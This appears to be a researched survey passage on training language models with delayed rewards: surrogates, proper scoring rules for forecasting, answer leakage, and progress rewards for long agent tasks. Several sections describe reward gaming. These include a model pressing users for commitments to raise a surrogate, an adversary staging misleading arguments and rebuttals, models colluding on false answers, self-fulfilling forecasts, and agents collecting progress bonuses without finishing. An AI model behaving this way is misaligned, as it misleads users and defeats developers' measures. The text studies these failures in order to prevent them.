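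The algorithm draws a random value from each show's range of uncertainty and recommends the show with the highest value. Shows with little data have wide ranges, so the algorithm sometimes tries them and learns more. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much listening this method loses on average compared with always recommending the best show. Before any 60-day results arrive, the limit shrinks in proportion to the uncertainty. In the example, the early data would reduce the limit to 60% of its original value, apart from a small rounding term.

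They tested the algorithm in simulations based on real listening records for 200 shows. One alternative learned only from whether people returned on the second day. It never settled on the best shows, so its losses kept growing. Another waited for full 60-day results and did about as badly until day 60. The tested algorithm, which used daily data, did almost as well as an idealized one that had all 60 days of data at once. When a new show replaced the oldest one every day, the tested algorithm lost less than half as much listening as either alternative.

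The advantage depended on what the model had learned from older shows. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that knowledge with a generic starting point, the algorithm did no better than one that waited for the full results.

Spotify then ran an A/B test for two months on a home-screen shelf of podcasts that the user hadn't heard. The control group's system learned only from discoveries at least 60 days old, and the other group's system also used partial results. The table gives the change per recommendation shown:

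| | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries (the user tries the show) | nearly 30% more | slightly fewer |
| Days listened within 60 days | over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes listened within 60 days | over 50% more | over 10% more |

Both groups saw almost the same number of recommendations, so the gain came from better choices. Judged on discoveries alone, the system would have looked slightly worse overall. The live system ranked shows by their estimated value, without the random draws, so the test is better evidence for the predictions than for the exploration. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on Spotify's records, which are confidential, but the first *Impatient Bandits* paper (2023) came with code and a synthetic dataset that gives comparable results. Sixty days of listening takes longer to measure than a click, but both measure engagement, and it is unclear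 whether people who listen more are better off.

### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate and killed patients

A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, which can turn into a fatal rhythm disturbance, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed extra beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. Patients first took a drug knowing which one it was, and those whose extra beats it suppressed could enter the randomized comparison. So the trial deliberately selected people in whom the surrogate, the frequency of extra beats, had improved.

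The trial assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs and 26 on placebo had died, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The deaths had these causes:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

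Patients on the drugs were about 2.6 times as likely to die of an arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* gives a preliminary ratio of 3.6. The trial stopped both drugs in April 1989. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, it continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when it stopped that too because of excess deaths.

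Surrogacy failed because the drugs affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats didn't capture, so a more accurate count wouldn't have revealed the danger. If the drugs had only suppressed extra beats, deaths would have fallen if the beats were a cause of death, or stayed the same if they were just a sign of a damaged heart. Deaths rose, so the drugs must have been doing some other harm, large enough to outweigh any benefit from suppressing the beats. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs caused fatal rhythm disturbances even in patients whose extra beats they had suppressed. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that researchers attributed the excess deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply.

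Comparability also matters when doctors apply the trial's result. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly extended it to patients with heart conditions the trial hadn't studied.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

A surrogate, like a learned judge, can predict well and still be a bad target, because optimization favors any action that raises the surrogate, even one that doesn't improve the outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of judging online advertisements by clicks. If the old advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in buying. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error, but a designer could find ways to increase that too.

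A calculation shows why the number of options matters. Suppose the predicted benefit of an ordinary action is its true benefit plus an independent error. The true benefit and the error each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One action in every 1,000 is a trick, with a predicted benefit of 6 and a true benefit of −1. Tricks are so rare that they lower the correlation between predicted and true benefit only from 0.71 to 0.70, so a test on randomly chosen actions would probably not detect them.

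Ten random actions have about a 1% chance of including a trick. With 1,000 actions, the chance is 63%, and if there is a trick, it will almost always look best, so someone who picks the most promising action will probably do harm. The most promising ordinary action would still help, but less than expected, because ordinary errors inflate its predicted benefit to about 4.6 when its true benefit is about 2.3.

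Optimizing a surrogate can work well when the options are limited and familiar. Spotify's system chooses from existing shows, and each prediction can be checked within 60 days. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose promotional discounts at the Boston Globe. Discounts chosen this way increased revenue over 18 months, whereas those chosen by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

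A language model has far more options than a recommender system, because it writes new outputs instead of choosing from a catalogue. Suppose developers found that users who report starting to follow financial advice within a week are usually better off a year later. If they rewarded a model for such reports, it might learn to recommend easy first steps, or to press users for a commitment. The reports would become more common, but they might no longer predict who is better off. This is the same over-optimization that affects learned graders, but developers could not confirm it for a year.

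To detect the change sooner, developers could add early measurements that persuasion can't easily influence, such as users' account balances. To find out whether the surrogate still works, they would have to randomly assign some users to get advice from either the new model or an older one, then wait for the real outcomes. They can't learn this from the old data, which contain no advice from the new model.

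## Training on forecasts that resolve later

Financial advice can be hard to judge even after a year, because the user might have done well anyway. Scoring a forecast only requires waiting for the outcome, so training on forecasts comes close to testing the effect of delay alone. Researchers have mostly avoided the delay by training on events that have already happened but the model doesn't know about. Models trained this way forecast better over days to months, but there is very little evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

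### Scoring a probability

One outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. But the reward can make honest numbers pay best on average. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probability, as far as the available information reveals it. The most common such rule is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so training uses the negative of the score as the reward. If the true probability is q, the average Brier score is

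$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero only when p = q. The squaring is essential, as an event with a 70% chance shows:

| Forecast | Average squared gap | Average gap without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the error is not squared, a forecaster scores best by claiming certainty. A reward for naming the right outcome has a related fault, because it treats a confident error and a cautious one alike. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that such rewards can worsen a model's *calibration* even while accuracy improves. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. The calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happen.

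The log score, another proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. It penalizes false certainty far more than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier penalty barely rises, while the log penalty reaches 6.9.

The choice between proper scoring rules seems to matter less than using one at all. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same 120-billion-parameter model on 7,076 questions with five rules. On 965 new questions, its Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.165 with either the Brier or the log reward. Forecasting 28.5% on every question, which is the share that resolved "yes", would score 0.204. Calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier reward and 0.043 with the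 log reward. A rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% did worse, with a Brier score of 0.173 and a calibration error of 0.095. The main comparison used one run per rule, so the small differences mean little.

### Training on a future that has already happened

A language model's training data stop at some date, its *knowledge cutoff*. The data don't cover events after the cutoff, but the developers know how those events turned out. They can pick a date after the cutoff, show the model only news from before that date, ask what will happen next, and score the answer immediately instead of waiting months for the result.

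Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question they chose a random date while betting was open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model headlines from before it. The reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw the questions in order of time and only once, because repeating them taught it the answers instead of how to forecast. In a larger run they added about 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles. They then tested the model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions:

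| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, which was probably at least ten times as large, but part of its lead may come from combining seven forecasts. Another version, trained with a different algorithm, scored 0.192, and its lead over o1 was not statistically significant. Both versions were much less accurate than the betting market. In a simulation, bets based on the combined forecasts still earned $52 on $433, almost entirely on questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. The forecasts therefore seem to have contained some information that was missing from the prices.

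The standard training algorithm divides rewards by their spread within each group. This helps DeepSeek's algorithm balance chat against mathematics, but it caused trouble here because it favours overconfident forecasts. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and half of the model's forecasts are 0.9 and half are 1. If the event happens, the forecast of 1 scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, 0.9 scores better by 0.19. On average, 0.9 scores better by 0.01, as it should. But the division makes both differences count equally, so training favours the forecast of 1, which scores better nine times out of ten.

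With the division, Turtel and colleagues found 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, some of them exactly 0 or 1. Without it the share was 7.9%, though the model also started to produce gibberish and switch between English and Chinese. Penalties for such text reduced the problem. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive a general formula for the distortion. In large groups, training acts as if outcome k had the probability

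$$\tilde q_k\propto\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

where σ_k is the spread of the forecasts' scores if k happens and ε is a tiny constant. In the example above, this turns 90% into 99.4%. With three or more possible outcomes the error can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

A proper reward can also teach a model to avoid guessing. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions without a list of options, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister. The model names an answer and gives a probability q that it is right. Under their version of the Brier score, a correct answer gets 2q − q² and a wrong one loses q². A guess with a 10% chance of being right, honestly reported, therefore gets 0.01 on average, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The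 model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding 1 point for a correct answer raised the average for the 10% guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Because the extra point doesn't depend on q, reporting the honest probability still gives the highest average reward.

Other experiments get more training out of each outcome. Ye and colleagues had a model forecast the same event on several dates, searching an archive that contained only articles published by each date. Their 1,028 events gave 3,965 forecasting tasks, and training on several dates per event worked better than training on one. On new events, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These Brier scores look high because they sum the errors over all of an event's possible outcomes. Spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771. Ye and colleagues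 also swapped the evidence that the trained and untrained models had found, and showed that training had improved both searching and forecasting. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a small model that was also trained to search, on about 2,100 questions, and reports that it beat every frontier model tested. It scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, a difference too small to show which is better.

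### When the future leaks into the past

Training on past events works only if the model doesn't already know the answers and can't find them out. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Training improved its Brier score from 0.247, about what always answering 50% would get, to 0.179. A version of Qwen3 seven times as large scored 0.211. They state that all the training events came after the model's cutoff. But Chandak and colleagues point out that Qwen3 has no official cutoff, that the models give inconsistent dates when asked, and that the weights came out in April 2025. The training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025 and the test forecasts from February 2025 onwards, so the model could have read about some of the events. The test would be more convincing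 if it used only events after April 2025.

News searches also leak answers, because websites update old articles and search engines rank pages using later information. Chandak and colleagues therefore searched a fixed archive, using only articles published at least a month before each event. They had language models write questions from about 248,000 news articles, but over 40% of the questions selected from these contained the answer. A model trained on the unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the wording. The model learned more from 10,000 fully filtered questions than from 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

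Selecting only resolved questions can by itself reveal the answers. Suppose that in June a researcher collects questions asking whether a minister will resign by December. The only ones already resolved are those where the minister resigned, so the answer is always yes. In a 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by using only questions due to close before they assembled it.

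Asking about events that haven't happened yet is a sure way to prevent leaks. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends testing models on such questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) also trains on them, keeping only questions that were still open when the model made its forecasts.

In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training waits for the real outcomes. Every evening at 20:00, a model searches the web and predicts about 500 next-day outcomes, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The system stores the forecasts and the steps that led to them. The next evening, it looks up the outcomes, uses them to assign rewards and updates the model. Over eight days, the accuracy and calibration of three small models generally improved.

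A delayed reward can work when the delay is a day and the stored outputs come from a nearly current model. Han and colleagues still discarded 35.65% of questions because their outcomes weren't available on time, and they leave longer delays to future work. Their models could also look up betting odds, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to copy other people's forecasts.

### Forecasts years ahead and consistency checks

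The questions in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* run for 7 to 90 days, and most of the other training questions are similarly short. Training on them might help with longer forecasts, since weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence are useful at any range. It could also teach a model to predict too little change over long periods. If a government has a 2% chance of falling in any month, a model trained on monthly questions learns to predict that it will survive, but the government has a 91% chance of falling within ten years.

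None of these studies measured accuracy over several years. Researchers could do so without waiting if they trained a model only on text from before, say, 2015 and tested it on the following decade, but they would have less training text.

Chandak and colleagues measured whether a model's forecasts agree with each other, which is faster than waiting for events to resolve. They applied checks developed by Paleka and colleagues to questions reaching as far as 2028. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the two Brier scores add up to 0.52 whatever occurs. Forecasts of 50% and 50% would add up to 0.50, so the inconsistent forecasts are certain to score worse. Someone betting against them could also guarantee a profit, and one of the measures, called arbitrage, is based on this.

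Other checks compare forecasts on different questions. An event can't be more likely by 2027 than by 2028, and two events together can't be more likely than either alone. Some checks connect near-term forecasts with long-term ones. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of a treaty by 2030. It also gives a 50% chance of talks this year, and puts the chance of the treaty by 2030 at 80% if the talks take place and 10% if they don't. The last three figures imply a 45% chance of the treaty, not 30%, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

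Training on short-range questions improved the arbitrage measure by 44% and a second, statistical measure by 19%. This is encouraging because the model wasn't rewarded for consistency, and Paleka and colleagues had found that consistent forecasters tend to be accurate. But a model can be perfectly consistent and still badly wrong, for example if it assumes that all peace talks succeed. Rewarding consistency directly might produce more models like that, because it is easier to make forecasts agree than to make them true. It would be safer to use consistency checks to supplement real outcomes.

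### Paying for a change in the forecast

Markets also let people get paid before an outcome is known. An inventor who convinces investors that a device will work can raise money years before anyone uses it. Someone who buys a bet at $0.40 and sells it at $0.60 makes $0.20 before the bet resolves, while the buyer waits for the outcome. In AI training, developers could train a forecaster on outcomes and then reward another model for work that changes the forecaster's predictions.

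Suppose the forecaster gives an experiment a 40% chance of success, and a model's argument raises this to 60%. If the experiment succeeds, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, so the argument earns 0.20 Brier points. If it fails, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.36, and the argument loses 0.20. With a true chance of q, the average gain is

$$0.20\,q-0.20\,(1-q)=0.40\,q-0.20$$

The argument earns a positive reward on average only when q is above 0.5, which is when 60% is closer to the truth than 40%. Developers have to wait for the experiment before training on this reward, unless they substitute a later forecast for the result. If new evidence moves the forecast to 70% next week, they can put 0.7 into the formula, give a reward of 0.08 immediately, and correct it when the result arrives. These early rewards are right on average if the later forecasts are well calibrated. Otherwise, the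 model can learn to exploit the forecaster's errors, as policies do with other learned judges.

*AI safety via market making*, by Evan Hubinger, proposes a version for questions whose answers nobody can look up. One model predicts what a person will believe at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, gives the person whatever information will move their belief furthest from that prediction. The first model then predicts again, and the process repeats until its predictions stop changing. In the market analogy, the first model sets the price and the adversary trades against it. A stable prediction should mean that no further argument would change the person's mind, so the prediction already takes the arguments into account.

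Hubinger stresses that the adversary must care only about the current step. An adversary that planned ahead could present a misleading argument that moves the person's estimate from 50% to 80%, then a rebuttal that moves it back. It would be rewarded for both shifts, even though the estimate ended where it started. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models and describes truth-seeking as an equilibrium of incentives, though whether the models settle on the truth depends on what the incentives reward.

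Hubinger's proposal bases rewards on what a person comes to believe, since no outcome ever resolves the question. People may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones, and he accepts that the process could then settle on a falsehood. His partial remedy is to let the adversary question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings, so it can earn a reward by exposing its earlier lies. This helps only with lies that the adversary can detect and explain to the person.

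Forecasts can also influence the events they describe. If a trusted forecaster gives a bank a 95% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. Suppose the bank would fail 95% of the time after that forecast and 50% of the time after a forecast of 50%. Both forecasts match the bank's resulting chance of failure, but their average Brier scores are about 0.05 and 0.25. Lower scores are better, so training would reward the forecast that makes the bank more likely to fail. Training on past events avoids this, because the outcome was fixed before the model made its forecast. For live training, Hubinger wants a forecaster that predicts what would happen if nobody acted on its forecast. Developers could approximate this by rewarding only forecasts that they keep secret.

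Another problem is that models rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on false answers when nothing tests their claims. Whether they all report the true probability or all report its opposite, a model that changes its answers alone loses reward. A researcher who designs markets for AI mathematics suggests that a small number of testable questions would be enough to break such false agreements, but calls this an untested hypothesis.

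It does work in a simple model. Let a share w of questions be testable, with a Brier penalty for error, and let the rest carry a squared penalty for differing from the other models' shared answer c. If the true probability is q, the best answer for one model is

$$p=wq+(1-w)c$$

With w at 5%, each model does best by moving 5% of the way from the shared answer towards the truth. If all of them repeat this, the error halves about every 14 rounds, and the only stable answer is the true one. This assumes the models can't tell which questions are testable. If they can, they could answer those truthfully and keep agreeing on false answers to the rest. That seems a real danger when the testable questions are about experiments and the others are about ethics.

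### Citations as a late verdict on research

Developers could train a model to forecast research success using citations, which take years to build up but are already available for old papers. The model would learn to predict which of two papers went on to get more citations. Comparing papers from the same field and month would keep it from favoring large fields and older papers. Once trained, the model could score new research ideas immediately. Leakage is a problem here too, because a language model's training data includes discussion of famous papers, and the model may recognize them instead of judging their ideas.

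Even a perfect forecast of citations wouldn't fully measure the quality of a research idea, because citations measure attention. Researchers also cite papers to reject them, as many did with Andrew Wakefield's discredited 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism. A well-known author or a useful dataset can attract citations to a weak idea. Ideas that nobody tried have no citations, so the judge can't learn which of them were worth trying. A model rewarded for predicted citations might also learn to propose whatever is fashionable. To check for this, developers would have to test some of its proposals, including some that the judge scored badly, and see which ones worked.

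## Rewarding partial progress in long tasks

In some work, most of the delay comes from doing the task, whereas a forecast may take a minute to write and months to score. An AI agent may search the web, write code or place orders for hundreds of steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. A single reward at the end is then the only feedback on all of those steps. Developers can speed up learning by rewarding progress along the way, but the agent may learn to collect those rewards without finishing the task.

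### Why one final reward teaches slowly

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.8 independently of the others, and the model earns a reward only if all 20 succeed. That happens in 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of attempts. If the model makes 16 attempts at each task, as in DeepSeek's training, all 16 fail 83% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. With 40 steps, only about one attempt in 7,500 succeeds.

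The final reward also carries little information about any one step. An average failed attempt gets almost 16 of its 20 steps right, but training treats all 20 as failures. If the model's success rate on one step rises from 80% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises only from 1.15% to 1.30%. A developer would need about 47,000 attempts with each version for that difference to reach two standard errors, compared with about 100 if they checked the step directly.

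Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, work out how the problem grows with the length of the task. They use a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the part of a training update that reflects real improvement with the part that comes from chance. With a single final reward, this ratio is proportional to p^(n/2) for a task of n steps that each succeed with probability p. The number of attempts needed grows with the inverse square of the ratio, so at p = 0.8, a 40-step task needs about 87 times as many attempts as a 20-step task.

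When each step is rewarded separately, the ratio grows with the square root of n if the steps are independent, because a longer task gives the model more to learn from. In a strict chain, where one mistake blocks everything after it, the ratio stays roughly constant. The model then has to learn the early steps first, since at p = 0.8 an average attempt at a 20-step chain completes only about four.

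### Bonuses that cancel out

A badly designed progress bonus can teach the wrong behaviour. For example, a delivery robot might start 10 metres from a door and get 10 points for reaching it, which ends the episode. To speed up learning, its developers add 1 point for every metre it moves closer. Driving straight to the door earns 20 points. But the robot loses nothing by moving away, so it can drive in a circle two metres across, getting two metres closer and then two metres further away on every lap. Thirty laps earn it 60 points without it ever reaching the door.

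The developers can fix this by deducting a point for every metre the robot moves away, so that each lap earns nothing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general form of this remedy in 1999, and it is now called *potential-based shaping*. The developer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the more promising the situation looks. Moving from one situation to the next then earns a bonus of

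$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the bonus is just the change in potential. Along a path, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The same cancellation works with discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

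If every final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add −Φ(s₀) to the total reward, whatever the agent does. This amount depends only on the starting state, so the bonuses don't change which policy is best.

The potential must drop to zero when an attempt ends, so that an agent doesn't keep bonuses for failing. Suppose its potential rises from 0 to 3 to 5 and the attempt then fails. The bonuses are +3, +2 and, at the end, −5. Without that last deduction, the agent would keep 5 points and might learn to favor attempts that look promising but fail over risky attempts that could succeed.

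A good potential is an estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed. A step that raises the estimate from 20% to 50% immediately earns a reward of 0.3. If the estimate is wrong, the final step corrects the total, so poor estimates can slow learning but don't change which policy is best.

Shaping helps only if the training algorithm gives different steps different credit. DeepSeek's algorithm gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on the answer's total reward minus the average total for a group of answers to the same prompt. Since the bonuses change all of those totals by the same amount, subtracting the average removes the bonuses.

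### Counting the steps of a known solution

Fu and colleagues measure progress against a worked solution. They divide the solution into *reasoning points*, such as the intermediate results in a proof, and count how many of them an attempt has reached. Each segment of the attempt earns the increase in that count:

$$\hat r_t=\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)$$

A model might skip some of the points by finding a shorter route to the answer than the worked solution, and a simple count would penalize it for this. The method gives credit for a skipped point once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. Reaching the final answer earns credit for all n points.

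Fu and colleagues call this reward unbiased. They prove that it has the same best policies as the final reward, provided that some policy reaches the answer every time. This holds because the segment rewards add up to the final count, which can't exceed n, and only a policy that always reaches the answer averages n.

The condition is hard to meet. Unlike potential-based shaping, this method lets failed attempts keep their points. Suppose a full solution earns ten points and the model is capable of only two approaches. The first always earns nine points but never reaches the answer. The second reaches the answer half the time and otherwise earns two points, so it averages six. Training then favours the first approach, even though it never succeeds. Taking the points back after a failure would prevent this, but it would also remove the incentive to make progress on problems the model never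 solves, where partial credit is most useful.

In the experiments, the benefit of partial credit grew with the length of the task. In one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, solved artificially generated mathematics problems whose shortest solutions had different lengths. A Gemini model judged which points each attempt had reached. The table shows success rates after equal amounts of training:

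| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, rewarding only the final answer worked well enough, and crediting each segment did slightly worse. At length 24, only crediting each segment made much difference. Rewarding segments for being logical did badly at every length, perhaps because a step can be valid without helping to solve the problem.

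On ordinary competition mathematics, the method raised accuracy on one competition from 35.4% to 37.9% but lowered it on another from 56.0% to 53.5%, compared with training on final answers alone. It helped more on a set of problems chosen because the starting model had failed all 16 attempts at each. Partial credit gave the model something to learn from on these problems, and the method outperformed the best alternative, which gives the model the beginning of a worked solution and trains it to continue from there.

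The proof doesn't cover those hard problems, as Fu and colleagues effectively concede. When the length limit in training is too short for the model to finish, the best policy under their reward is to collect as many points as possible, which turned out to be useful. In tests with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model trained with a limit of 4,000 did better than the one trained with 8,000. The 8,000-token model had learned to guess an answer early, probably because it could sometimes finish within its limit. The 4,000-token model had no chance of finishing, so it never learned to guess early.

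The guarantee also assumes that the judge counts correctly. To choose the judge's instructions, Fu and colleagues gave the policy longer and longer portions of the worked solution and measured how often it succeeded. The judge's count should rise with the success rate, and their rank correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a standard rubric. A judge that passes this test may still give credit for results that an attempt only implies, as Mahmoud and colleagues' weak verifier did.

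### Looking back from successful attempts

Many tasks have no worked solution, but some attempts at them succeed. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the steps in successful attempts to judge the steps in all the other attempts. The paper calls this hindsight, but unlike Liang and colleagues' method for shopping advice, it doesn't involve simulating consequences.

A language model rarely writes exactly the same action twice, so its developers can't simply count how often an action leads to success. "Who is the president?" and "I want to know who the president is" are different strings of text with the same purpose. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a small language model to turn each action, together with the situation it was taken in, into a point in space, placing actions with similar meanings close together. They then compare where the points from successful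 attempts lie with where the current policy's points lie, by finding the score v that best separates the two groups:

$$\max_v\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{successful}}[v(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{current}}[v(z)]\quad\text{with}\quad |v(z)-v(z')|\le d(z,z')$$

The constraint means the scores of two actions can't differ by more than the distance d between them. The maximum is the *Wasserstein distance* between the groups, which is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. An action gets a high score if it lies where successful actions are common and the policy's own actions are still rare. For example, if successful attempts usually start by looking up a person named in the question, that search gets credit even in an attempt that later fails. Training uses a weighted average of this step score and the ordinary credit for the final result.

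They tested the method on answering questions with a search engine and on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. They compared it with DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm and with PPO, which here trains a second network to predict the final reward from each situation. The method's "online" version uses successes from current attempts, and its "offline" version uses a fixed collection from the starting model.

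| Method | Search, 3B model | Search, 7B model | TextCraft, 3B model | TextCraft, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6% | 40.5% | 76% | 89% |
| GRPO | 34.7% | 39.5% | 81% | 87% |
| Hindsight, online | 37.5% | 44.1% | 84% | 93% |
| Hindsight, offline | 39.2% | 43.9% | 86% | 93% |

The results for search are averages over three runs. With the larger model, the GRPO runs were unstable and sometimes collapsed suddenly, while the hindsight runs improved steadily. Computing the step scores took about 0.8% of the training time.

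Jiang and colleagues say that the gains are especially large on questions that need several pieces of information, and attribute this to better credit for individual steps. Their averages don't clearly support this. For the smaller model, the offline version beat GRPO by 4.5 points on those questions and by 4.6 on simpler ones. The method helped, but if better step credit were the whole reason, it should have helped more on the questions that need more information.

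The step scores are less faithful to the final result than potential-based shaping, because nothing makes them cancel. Jiang and colleagues accept some bias in return for less noise. The distances between actions limit how much their scores can vary, while the usual estimates have no such limit. The bias is small when actions with similar meanings lead to similar results. But searches for the president in 1960 and the president in 1961 have similar meanings, and only one of them may answer the question. Useless habits also earn credit if they are more common in successful attempts than elsewhere.

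Including the final result in the average limits this bias. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues left out the final result and trained the smaller model on step scores alone, and it performed only marginally worse. They suggest doing this when outcomes take a lot of time or money to evaluate. The method still needs successful attempts, though, and someone has to judge those first.

### One grade for ninety days of decisions

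Even the longest of these tasks take a model minutes, and their steps affect each other in fairly simple ways. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) studies a harder case. In its simulation, a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler every morning for 90 days and is graded only at the end, on the change in the value of the business. All three researchers work at Oro AI, which built the simulation as its own benchmark.

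Mistakes in the simulation often do damage weeks later. A restaurant whose deliveries fall 10% short for three weeks cuts its future orders by two thirds. Shoppers leave when shelves are empty, but the sales records don't show the lost sales. The model can cover a shortage with emergency purchases, but these cost about two and a half times the wholesale price and use up cash it needs for later stock.

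Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 over the 90 days. A scripted buyer that follows wholesalers' usual practice made $10,795. The models also found it much easier to notice a problem than to act on it. In 323 runs where customers reacted to shortages, the models connected falling orders with their own earlier shortages in 69, and they protected every customer within three days in only 12 of those 69. The count of 12 excludes protection that a model had set up in the first two days.

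Bansal and colleagues first tried fast feedback, using daily scores for restocking individual products. Profit over 90 days fell even though the daily scores rose. Minimum-order fees, ageing stock and a shared pool of cash make one day's purchases affect another's, so decisions that looked good individually combined to reduce profit. Copying successful runs by leading models didn't work either. After training on 65,235 recorded actions from those runs, an open model broke down in 17 of 24 test runs and never beat the run it had to match.

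Their third method still graded the model on the final result, but started it partway through the simulation so that the result came sooner. They restored the simulation to a recorded morning between days 60 and 85 and had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, continue from there to the end four times. A continuation earned 1 if it finished with more profit than the recorded run and 0 otherwise. All the runs shared the same past and the same future chance events, so differences in profit came from the decisions made after that morning. In one group, the recorded run had lost $3,632. Continuations that lost $2,725 and $2,883 earned 1, and those that lost $3,725 and $3,737 earned 0.

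After only four updates, they tested the model on a business it hadn't seen, with 12 runs before training and 12 after:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times the model withdrew customers' protection, per run | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Runs that lost over $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The average improved by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so this could easily be chance. The change in how consistently the model protected its customers is more convincing. The model recognized the effects of empty shelves in roughly 85% of cases, about as often as before, so training seems to have changed its behavior more than its recognition of the problem.

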